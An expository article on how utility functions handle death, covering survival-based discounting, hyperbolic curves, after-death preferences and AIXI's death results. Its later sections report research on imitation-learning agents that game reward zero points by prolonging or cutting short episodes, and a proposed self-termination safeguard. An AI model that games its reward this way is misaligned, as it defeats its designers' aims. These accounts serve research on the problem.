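# How to represent death, and preferences about what follows it, in utility functions for AI alignment

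## Preferences, utility functions and the problem that people die

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe and predict choices, and philosophers use them to work out which choices are rational. They are also used in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with people's values. A system that acts for someone needs a model of that person's preferences, and the model is usually a utility function. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this approach the dominant practice in the field, but argue that preferences are the wrong basis for alignment.

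A model of people's preferences has to allow for the fact that they die. A benefit that comes next year may come too late for the person who chose it. People also have preferences about what happens after their own death, such as who inherits their house. And a function that scores a life year by year must assign a value to the years after death, even if that value is zero.

### What the numbers mean

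A preference is a comparison, so the numbers that represent it give only the order of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holiday destinations. Any three increasing numbers can represent that ranking, so they don't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

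The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured the distances with lotteries. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences. Without further assumptions, no outcome has an absolute utility, so the number assigned to being dead has meaning only relative to the numbers assigned to other outcomes.

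The lottery method assumes that gambles are ranked by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 in any weather. Without it, the walker either gets wet (0) or stays dry and unencumbered (10), so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella.

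Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome raises the averages to 105 and 104. The advice stays the same, because the probabilities for each option sum to one and each option therefore gains exactly 100. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number also leaves the advice unchanged. Changing the relative distances between outcomes can change the advice, even if their order stays the same. For example, if being encumbered is worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking free 8, the order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now averages 4.4, against 4 for taking it.

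### How an AI system might learn such a function

Nobody can write down a number for every outcome they might face, so a system has to infer the utility function from evidence. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values from its behaviour, given a model of how it chooses. The usual model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, allows for mistakes by making the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility of that choice). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. The system then looks for a utility function that would make the observed choices likely.

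People can also supply judgements directly, for example as numerical ratings. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, notes that ratings are costly and slow to collect, and that the same person may rate the same answer differently from one day to the next. Comparisons work better. Someone who cannot give a paragraph a meaningful score can still say that it is better than another one, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has become the main method for aligning language models, developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward function, which gives the system a number for a step or a piece of behaviour. They then train the system to score highly on it. The economics survey distinguishes this from inverse reinforcement learning because the aim is to learn from judgements, not to explain somebody's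 conduct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still relates the learned rewards to what statisticians commonly describe as estimates of a latent utility, one that nobody observes directly.

The standard formula for comparisons appears in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025). If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two pieces of behaviour, the probability that a person prefers A is

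exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

If the reward for A is one unit higher than the reward for B, the probability of choosing A is about 73 per cent. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so comparisons reveal only the difference between rewards. Researchers have extended this family of choice models to ordinary language, so a sentence like "I want my sister to have the piano" can also serve as evidence of a preference.

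All of these methods assume something about how preferences turn into behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not let a learner rule out that a person is acting to *minimise* the satisfaction of their preferences. A learner therefore needs something besides behaviour to infer a person's values, including when the behaviour is a choice influenced by the prospect of death.

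### Moments of a life and histories of the world

Utility functions also differ in what they give numbers to. One kind gives a number to each moment of a person's life and adds them up. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) use the pleasure or distress of each moment, which they call "instant utility", and weight early and late moments equally. They also argue that the scale has a natural zero, the experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. This claim is one example of the further assumption that turns relative numbers into absolute ones.

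People's judgments of an experience do not always match the sum of their moment-by-moment reports. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients, in which doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The added minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came before. Those patients judged the whole procedure less bad, despite more total discomfort. A system would therefore learn a different utility function from patients' later judgments than from the sum of their minute-by-minute reports.

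Economists have a related sum, the discounted-utility model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces its history. A person's utility today is the utility of this period's consumption, plus δ times the utility of the next period's, plus δ² times that of the one after, and so on. A δ of 0.95 means a benefit loses 5 per cent of its weight with each period of delay. The model cannot represent preferences about the shape of a life, such as preferring steady contentment to a series of highs and lows with the same discounted total. Samuelson did not present it as a theory of welfare and called its central assumption "completely arbitrary".

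When utility is a sum over a person's moments, death ends the sum, which amounts to valuing every later period at zero. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example. An agent can repeatedly choose a safe action with a reward of 1, or a perilous action with a reward of 2 and a one-in-two chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first round's reward counts for a half, the second's for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing peril is worth only 2/3, because the agent has to survive each round to collect its reward. Adding a constant to each reward can now change which option ranks higher, because the safer course collects the constant in more rounds on average. This was harmless in the umbrella case, where each option got the constant once.

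The other kind of function ranks world-histories, which are complete courses of events, including what happens after a given person's death. For example, two histories might be identical until a woman dies. In one, her daughter inherits her house. In the other, a clerk loses the will and the house goes to a cousin she disliked. A function that adds up the value of each moment of the woman's life gives both histories the same total, but a function over world-histories can rank the first higher.

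Researchers on idealised AI agents drew a similar distinction for different reasons. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) defines utility over sequences of perceptions, which de Blanc concedes is like supposing that people care about their perception of family and friends instead of the family and friends themselves. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defines utility partly over the states of the environment, as the agent's model represents them. Hibbard wanted to keep agents from deluding themselves by manipulating their own observations, but a utility function defined this way can also cover events that a person will never observe, including everything after their death.

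Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility for each complete history of an agent's actions and observations, but this change does not by itself settle how to value death. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, which leaves some probability missing. If we interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, we have to assign utilities to histories that end. We can also interpret it as ignorance about what comes next, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death.

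Functions over histories also have a drawback: they are so flexible that any behaviour maximises one of them. Whatever a person does, it maximises the function that assigns 1 to the histories in which she does it and 0 to all others. Many functions will therefore fit her choices, and a system that tries to learn the right one from those choices alone needs prior assumptions about which features of a history a person could care about.

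### £100 now or £150 in a year

A single choice shows the difficulty. A woman who may die within the year is offered £100 now or £150 in a year, and she takes the £100. If she died before the £150 was due, it would go to her heirs. Research on patience relies heavily on choices of this form, called "money earlier or later". Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, found them in more than 60 per cent of the empirical papers they surveyed.

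Suppose that she values money in proportion to its amount. Then £150 in a year is worth

150 × δ × (s + (1 − s) × b)

to her now. Here s is her survival probability, the chance that she is alive when the money comes. The discount factor δ is the weight she gives a benefit only because it comes later, with all risk of not receiving it left out; δ = 1 means that delay as such does not bother her. The after-death weight b is how much a benefit counts for her if it arrives after her death, compared with the same benefit received alive. At b = 1 she cares as much about the money reaching her heirs as about having it herself, and at b = 0 she does not care at all. The bracket is an ordinary expected-utility average: with probability s the money counts in full, and with probability 1 − s it counts for b. She takes the £100 whenever δ × (s + (1 − s) × b) is less than two-thirds.

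Very different women pass that test, as these illustrative values show:

| Why she takes the £100 | δ | s | b | Present worth of the £150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cares less about later benefits | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | £90 |
| She expects to be dead | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | £90 |
| She cares little what happens once she is dead | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | £90 |

The choice is the same in every row, so a system given only the choice could not tell the women apart. It would need to, because they would choose differently if their circumstances or beliefs changed. If a new treatment made survival certain, the second and third women would value the later payment at the full £150 and wait, while the first would still take the £100. If the second woman learned that her chance of survival was 0.6 rather than 0.2, the £150 would be worth £120 to her and she would wait, though the third woman, with the same chance, would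 not. The survival probability is a belief, which a doctor can correct, while the other two symbols describe what she cares about.

Economists have long distinguished some of these reasons. In 1834, John Rae listed the uncertainty of life among the things that discourage saving, and observed that "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals." Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and reserve "time preference" for preferring to have utility sooner. In their terms, every factor that multiplies the 150 counts as time discounting, but only δ counts as time preference.

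The formula makes two simplifications that matter for real data. First, it does not account for most people valuing an extra pound less the more they already have. If value rose with the square root of the amount, £150 would be worth only about 1.22 times as much as £100, and a woman with a combined weight of 0.8 would take the £100. The formula predicts that she would wait for the £150. Second, it assumes that she consumes a payment on the day it arrives. Cohen and colleagues object that only people who cannot borrow or save, or who give no thought to the future, behave like that. If she could borrow cheaply against the £150, she would do best to choose it, however impatient she was.

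The case also assumes that death ends experience. Philosophers disagree about whether it also ends the person's existence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) contrasts the "termination thesis", that death annihilates us, with the view that people can go on existing for a time as corpses. The assumption is compatible with both views, since a corpse feels nothing. If death ends experience, a function that adds up her experiences must set b at zero, whatever she says about her heirs. Any pleasure she takes in the thought of their inheritance occurs while she is alive.

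Anyone who wants a system to act on this woman's preferences faces three questions. The first is whether impatience like hers is a real value, which the system should respect even after the danger has passed, or a by-product of expecting to die. The second is whether her wishes about the time after her death still count once she can no longer be glad or sorry about the outcome. The third is how a formal model should represent death, since the utility it assigns to being dead can change which risks a system will take on her behalf.

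## How the risk of dying makes people favour the present

Suppose the woman choosing between £100 now and £150 in a year does not mind waiting (δ = 1), places no value on money that arrives after her death (b = 0) and has a 50% chance of surviving the year (s = 0.5). The £150 is worth 150 × 0.5 = £75 to her, so she takes the £100. An immortal woman who halved the value of anything a year away would also value the £150 at £75 and make the same choice.

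### A constant risk looks like a constant discount

The mortal and immortal women also rank any series of payments the same way if the mortal woman's hazard rate, her chance of dying in the next short period given survival so far, never changes. Suppose she has an even chance of surviving each year, whatever her age. Her chance of surviving two years is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so £150 due in two years is worth £37.50 to her. She multiplies a payment due in t years by 0.5^t, as does the immortal woman with δ = 0.5. Both value a series by adding up the values of its payments, so they rank every series alike, and an observer who saw only these choices could not tell which of them was mortal.

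In continuous time, if the hazard rate is a constant λ, the survival probability falls at a rate of λ times its current level. The probability of surviving to time t is therefore s(t) = e^(−λt), which equals δ^t when δ = e^(−λ). For δ = 0.5, λ is about 0.69 per year.

Computer scientists use the same equivalence in reinforcement learning, where a discount factor γ corresponds to δ. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, of entering a state that yields no reward and has no exit, such as the death of an organism, engine failure or somebody shutting down a robot. A discount factor therefore implies a life expectancy. In *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017), a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a mean lifetime of 19 periods. For a machine that acts once an hour and has a 70 per cent chance of lasting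 20 years, or 175,200 steps, *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calculates a factor of about 0.999998. A factor of 0.99 per hour would correspond to a machine that lasts four days on average.

Economists usually trace the treatment of survival in models of saving to Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. In Yaari's model, a person's expected lifetime utility is the sum, over all ages t, of

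s(t) × α(t) × u(c(t)),

where c(t) is consumption at age t, u is the utility it brings and α(t) is the weight that pure time preference gives to that age. (A further version adds a term for bequests.) With a constant δ, α(t) is δ^t. Survival and time preference simply multiply, so the total discount rate is the hazard rate plus the rate of time preference. An outside observer sees only the total, as Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, points out.

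### When she does not know her risk

The equivalence so far assumes that the woman knows her hazard rate. Suppose she is waiting for a diagnosis. She is equally likely to have the disease or not, and her chance of surviving each year is 0.5 if she has it and 0.9 if she doesn't. Her chance of being alive in t years is ½ × 0.5^t + ½ × 0.9^t, so her chance of surviving the first year is 0.7. But if she is still alive after five years, the chance that she never had the disease is about 0.95, and her chance of surviving the sixth year is 0.88.

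Sums of this form also appear in engineering, where a designer may want to add several costs that each have their own discount factor. *Death and Discounting* (Shwartz, 2001) confirms that a single discount factor represents a random lifetime. It also shows that a mixture of factors represents a process about which the decision-maker has only partial information, and does not in general represent several processes running on different time scales. In the example, the missing information is the woman's diagnosis.

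*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) explains that the best plan can change over time under a mixture of discount factors, whereas with a single factor there is always a best plan that depends only on the current situation. If the number of situations and actions is finite, though, after some date every action in the best plan for the mixture must also be best for the most patient factor alone. This makes sense if the discount factors represent chances of survival, because anyone still alive by then very probably had the low hazard all along.

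In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou extended the average to a whole range of possible hazard rates. Suppose that the woman's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are the most likely and very high ones are possible but rare. Her chance of being alive at time t is the average of e^(−λt) over those beliefs:

s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

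with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is the hyperbolic curve, which psychologists have fitted to the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons. It falls steeply at first and then flattens out. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that Sozou's explanation leaves out any dislike of waiting as such. The whole curve comes from beliefs.

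Other beliefs give other curves. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, list several, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the general formula for a gamma distribution, of which the exponential is a special case. The figures below apply their formulas to beliefs that all have a mean hazard of 1 per year:

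| Belief about the hazard rate | Survival probability s(t) | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1 | e^(−t) | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 1/(1 + t/2)² | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Uniform from 0 to 2 | (1 − e^(−2t))/(2t) | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | 1/(1 + t) | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The average risk is the same in every row, but uncertainty about it makes a person at least several hundred times more likely to be alive in ten years. Nearly all of this increase comes from a small chance that the risk is very low.

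Fedus and colleagues wanted learning agents to use hyperbolic discount curves. Standard algorithms find the value of one state from the value of the next, a shortcut that relies on exponential discounting. They therefore had one neural network estimate values under many exponential discount factors at once, then took a weighted sum. For k = 1, the plain average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t), which gives 1/2 at t = 1 and 1/3 at t = 2.

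They tested the method in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among paths. Path number i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. The agent trained with hyperbolic discounting and no danger. In the test there was no discounting, but each episode had a hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, so the agent could die on the way. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor they tried, 0.975. That factor picked the right path but misjudged the values of the others. For example, a path of 100 steps with a reward of 10 is worth 10/(1 + 0.05 × 100), or about 1.7, but a factor of 0.975 gives only 0.8.

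The advantage of hyperbolic discounting depends on the agent not knowing the hazard rate. If the agent knows the single true rate, exponential discounting at that rate is best. *Discounting Strategies for Planning in Hazardous Environments* (Salvador, 2024) likewise found hyperbolic discounting most useful when the hazard rate was redrawn each episode. For hazard rates that stay fixed or drift, Salvador built an agent that revises its estimate of the rate between episodes and adjusts its exponential discount factor to match. This agent performed nearly as well as agents that were told the rate.

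### Why surviving does not change the plan

Suppose the woman has Sozou's beliefs with k = 1. Her chance of living through the coming year is 1/2, so she still takes £100 now over £150 in a year. Offered £100 in ten years or £150 in eleven, she multiplies each sum by her chance of surviving to collect it, 1/11 or 1/12, gets about £9 and £12.50, and prefers to wait. Many researchers take this pattern as a sign that she will change her mind. They reason that in ten years the second choice will have become the first, so she will take the £100.

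She will still wait as planned if she learns from still being alive. Surviving ten years is evidence that her hazard rate is low, and her chance of living one more year is now (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12, so the £150 is worth £137.50 to her. Her preference would also stay the same for any other pair of dates and any beliefs about survival. When she reaches a given date, she divides the survival probabilities of both options by her chance of having lived that long, which doesn't change which option is worth more.

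Halevy proves more generally that a person who updates correctly on having survived keeps to her plans if and only if her pure time preference is constant, whatever the pattern of her mortality. Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, reaches a similar result for people who discount only because they may not live to enjoy a benefit. If they maximise expected utility, and the chance of receiving the benefit falls steadily towards zero with delay, they never reverse a choice just because time has passed.

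People do seem to reverse such choices. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) borrows the example of a tax return that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. In February, most people would supposedly choose the earlier date, but they would put the job off when April came. Dasgupta and Maskin complain that "hyperbolic discounting" is now used for both greater patience about distant choices and a change of mind about one choice as it draws near. Sozou's model explains the first but not the second. They even argue that the model predicts the opposite of the second, with people growing more resolved to do their taxes on 1 April. That seems too strong, since the ratio between the values of the two options stays fixed, but either way the model produces no reversal.

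Their own explanation is uncertainty about when a benefit will arrive. Blackberries are a better meal than raspberries but usually ripen later. A blackbird waits for them partly because they might ripen early. Each day without ripe fruit makes an early harvest less likely, which lowers the value of waiting for blackberries more than for raspberries, so at some point the bird sensibly switches to raspberries. Another possible cause, according to Saito, is that people may not rank gambles by expected utility.

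Sozou's model also doesn't account for the hazard of death rising with age after childhood, which should make people less patient about distant choices, not more. Halevy answers that people also differ in frailty and don't know their own. A person's hazard rises as she ages, but her estimate of her frailty falls as she survives, and if the second effect is stronger, she will appear to discount hyperbolically. She may also doubt that whoever promised the money will pay, and a promise that has held for ten years will probably hold for an eleventh.

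If a system that learns from the woman's answers attributes the whole curve to her time preference, it will wrongly predict that she will depart from her plan, and may offer to lock up her savings to prevent this. It will predict that she keeps to the plan if it attributes the curve to her beliefs about survival.

### Impatience without time preference

Yaari's model includes time preference, δ, because mortality risk alone may not explain all of someone's impatience. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, argues that mortality could explain the rest too. He drops both time preference and Yaari's assumption that a person is neutral about risks to the total amount of good in her life. The utility of a whole life becomes φ(total), where the total is the undiscounted sum of the utilities of its moments and φ flattens out as the total grows. A person with this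 utility function would rather be sure of one good period and one bad one than toss a coin for two good or two bad. She is also averse to risks to the length of her life.

A two-period example shows how this produces impatience. Let φ be the square root, and let each period of life bring 4 units of enjoyment. The woman is certain to live through the first period and has an even chance of living through the second. She can have 5 extra units now, or X extra units in the second period if she is still alive then.

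If she takes the 5 now, a short life totals 9 and a long one 13, and the average of their square roots is (3 + 3.61)/2 = 3.30. If she waits, a short life totals only 4 and a long one 8 + X, for an average of (2 + √(8 + X))/2. The two averages are equal when X is about 13.2. Survival risk by itself would justify asking for 10, because she has an even chance of collecting. She asks for more because waiting adds the bonus only to the long life, which is already the better one, while taking the 5 now would also improve the short life. If she were certain to survive, she would need only X = 5, since both options would then total 13, so she has no preference for the present apart from the risk of dying.

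An observer who assumed Yaari's model would explain her demand for 13.2 by a δ of about 0.76, and this one choice could not prove the observer wrong. More generally, Bommier shows that as long as everyone faces the same fixed pattern of mortality, the model without time preference can reproduce the choices of anyone in Yaari's model who has a positive discount rate, as closely as one likes. The two models' predictions differ when mortality changes. If a treatment made the woman's survival certain, Yaari's model with δ = 0.76 would predict that she still asks for 6.6 later in place of 5 now, while Bommier's would predict that she asks for 5. A fall in mortality can therefore make people much more patient than economists usually assume. Bommier noted in 2007 that no empirical study had yet tested Yaari's model using differences in mortality between people.

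The result that risk aversion adds to impatience depends on each moment alive being worth at least zero, the value of being dead in the model. If the woman faced only misery in her second period, a short life would no longer be the outcome to insure against.

### A loan repaid after death

*Mortality and Discounting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that exponential discounting leaves mortal people open to exploitation. Someone who discounts by 5 per cent a year has a discount factor of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, for a date 100 years away, so she values £1 now the same as about £169 then. If a trader offers to repay £170 in 100 years for a £1 loan today, she should accept by her own discount curve, even if she cannot live that long and will certainly be dead when the money comes. An exponential curve never reaches zero, so the trader can always tempt her with a large enough sum due after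 her death. The post concludes that any method of discounting must either neglect mortality or allow people to reverse their choices.

The trick only works if one curve has to do two jobs. In the formula from the £150 choice, the promise is worth

170 × 0.95^100 × (s + (1 − s) × b).

Her survival probability for that date is zero, so the bracket equals b. If she doesn't care what happens after her death, the promise is worth nothing to her and she keeps her pound. Her preferences don't reverse either, because Halevy's theorem holds for a survival probability of any shape, including one that reaches zero, provided δ stays constant and she updates on being alive.

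If her heirs matter to her as much as she does, b is 1 and the promise is worth slightly more than £1 to her. She accepts, and nobody has exploited her, because she wanted her great-grandchildren to get the £170. At b = 0.5 the promise is worth about 50p, and she would want about £340 for her heirs before accepting. Whether the trader's offer exploits her therefore depends on her after-death weight, which a discount curve alone doesn't include.

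The post anticipates part of this reply, objecting that a good discount curve should already cover uncertainty about payment, since that uncertainty was one of the reasons for discounting. That is a fair criticism of anyone who fits a single exponential curve to a person's choices and then extends it past her lifespan. A constant 5 per cent annual risk of death would give her a small chance of living another century, or even another thousand years.

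The terms of a contract can also depend on whether she survives. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* (Barro and Friedman, 1977) assumes that people can take out loans that are cancelled if they die. At zero interest, someone with a chance p of dying before repayment receives £1 and repays £1/(1 − p) only if she survives. The reverse contract is an annuity. With an even chance of survival, £100 now would buy her £200 in a year if she is alive. With b = 0 and δ = 1, that is worth exactly £100 to her, so the risk of death no longer gives her a reason to take the money now. A system advising her should look for terms like these before concluding that she should spend early.

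### When the risk depends on what she does

Replacing mortality with one discount factor also requires the risk to be the same whatever the person does, which is often not the case. Suppose a dangerous job pays 2 at the start of each year and gives a worker a 0.8 probability of surviving each year, while a safe job pays 1 with a survival probability of 0.95. Expected lifetime pay is 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 for the dangerous job and 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 for the safe one. Using a single factor of 0.9 for both reverses the ranking, making the dangerous job worth 20 and the safe one 10.

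The remedy is to let the factor vary. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by giving each combination of situation and action its own probability of continuing. It also uses discounting to simplify a safety requirement, replacing a minimum chance of survival at each future step with a minimum for a weighted average over all steps, in which later steps count for less. A plan that leads to certain death can therefore meet the requirement. If the weights shrink by 1 per cent per step, a plan that is perfectly safe for 300 steps and then certainly fatal has an average survival probability of 95 per cent.

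In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) gives an argument for variable discounting that doesn't rely on death. An agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up, and Pitis also assigns values to several routes that involve jumping. None of these values looks irrational, but no model with one state per path and one fixed discount factor can reproduce them all. With a factor of 0.9, a model that fits most of the routes has to give two of the others values of −30 and −20, which reverses the order Pitis gave them.

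Pitis then proposes seven axioms for rational preferences. Four are the usual axioms of expected utility. Another requires dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent ranks plans the same way just before and just after taking an action. The axioms allow the discount factor to depend on the current state and action, and even to exceed 1 for a while, provided that the agent discounts in the long run. A factor above 1 cannot be a survival probability, so some of the apparent discounting in such a model must express what the agent values.

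Pitis also shows that a suitable model with a fixed discount factor can match the value of the agent's best plan, though it may give the wrong values for worse plans. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because the people whose behaviour it analyses seldom follow their best plan.

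## What value a utility function gives to being dead

Most of the calculations so far gave the time after death a value of zero. Whether zero is high or low depends on the values the function gives to living. Suppose a person can live for ten more periods, each worth 0.3, or die at once. Living is worth 3 and dying 0. If we subtract 1 from every living period, each is worth −0.7 and all ten are worth −7, so the function now ranks immediate death above living.

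Subtracting 1 from the utility of each period of life wouldn't change the ranking of lives if they were all equally long. Two lives of ten periods both lose 10, so the better one stays better, but a life of four periods loses only 4 and so improves relative to both. We can keep the original ranking by also subtracting 1 from each period after death. Over a ten-period horizon, immediate death is then worth −10 and living is worth −7, so the gap is 3 again. The ranking depends on the difference in utility between a period of life and a period of being dead.

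### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this problem in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI takes an action, receives a percept (an observation and a reward), and repeats. It predicts percepts by averaging over a vast class of hypotheses, with more weight on simpler ones. Some of these hypotheses leave the missing probability that Wyeth and Hutter later discussed, and Martin and colleagues interpret it as the probability of death:

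L = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts).

If the only possible percepts after some action have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the agent's chance of dying. This interpretation fits the formalism because an agent that receives no percept can take no further action.

A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives the same reward in every period. Martin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to modelling death as missing probability if that reward is zero. Assigning an environment's missing probability to a death state with zero reward doesn't change the value of any plan. A plan's value is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities, and neither missing probability nor a reward of zero adds anything to that sum. With missing probability, the agent therefore acts as if death were worth zero, even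 though nobody specified that value.

Two theorems apply to an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided that some alternative has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, so that an agent would end its own operation once it became capable of doing so. They concede that such an agent would pose its own safety risk.

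For AIXI itself, which has to learn what its environment is like, the problem concerns its beliefs. Every risky hypothesis has a safe twin, which makes the same predictions about percepts but leaves out the chance of death. Suppose the agent really has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step. After it has survived 20 steps, the weight of the true hypothesis relative to its safe twin has fallen to 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, of its starting level. The ratio can never recover, because only the agent's death would favour the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that, on the course AIXI actually follows, its estimate of its risk of dying tends to zero whatever the true risk.

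The 12 per cent is also the agent's chance of surviving 20 steps, so most agents in this environment die before they become so confident. Under this result, an agent can still be cautious about actions it has never tried. If it always stays away from a cliff, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe and can go on believing that a jump would kill it. A system that advises a person can avoid the error more directly, since it can learn from other people's deaths.

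### The same fault in learned rewards

Programmers have made the same unstated choice in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. In a common version, a neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that these methods give a reward of zero to everything after an episode ends. One popular reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so agents can gain more reward by prolonging the episode. Another, log D, is always negative, so agents can lose less reward by ending the episode early.

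The example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second, then to the goal, earning rewards of about 0.3 and 0.477. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477, or about 0.77. An agent could instead return from the second state to the first once before going to the goal. The step back earns about zero because the expert never made it, but the agent then earns the 0.3 again. Its discounted total is about 1.06, so it scores higher by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

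Kostrikov and colleagues also fixed D at 0.5 for every move, which removes all information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it gets into a bad position, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. It had learned to stay upright because every step earned the same positive reward. On tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. A good score in this field may therefore come from the zero point and be no evidence that the agent has learned the expert's aims. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this with two tasks in which the agent can end the episode early. The reward per step is +1 in one and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always prolongs episodes does well on the first and badly on the second.

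The fix is to add a death state, marked with an extra indicator, to the records of both the expert and the agent, and to let the algorithm learn that state's reward as it does for any other state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of r in every later period adds up to 99r, so small errors in r become large errors in the total. Kostrikov and colleagues found that inserting this sum directly made training much less stable than building it up step by step. *LS-IQ* (2023) later used a closed formula of this kind in a different algorithm.

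Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, point out that a single death state can reward an agent for failing. In one of their grid worlds, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. If both endings lead to the same death state, the large value the agent learns for finishing also rewards it for touching the lava. They propose a reward that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1 − D), with no learned end state. Their argument for it assumes a discriminator that already recognises every expert move. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, rewards of this form are mostly negative early in training, because the agent's clumsy moves are easy to tell from the expert's, so agents learn to finish early. A model of a person's preferences with only one death state has a similar problem, because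 it gives the same value to every death, whatever happens to the person's family or plans afterwards.

Learning from comparisons doesn't solve the problem by itself, because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the agent gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. A learned reward of +1 per step fits comparisons between equally long clips of behaviour just as well, but under that reward the agent does best by never reaching the goal. For the same reason, a system that asks a woman only about pairs of lives that both last until 80 will never learn how she values the years between 70 and 80 against being dead.

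Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip by how far it departs from the best course of action, rather than by the sum of its rewards. If so, adding a constant to every reward could change their answers, because it can change which course is best, and a learner could use those answers to work out the zero point. In a simple delivery game, this model predicted human answers better than the usual one. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), describes another solution, which adds steps with zero reward after each episode ends.

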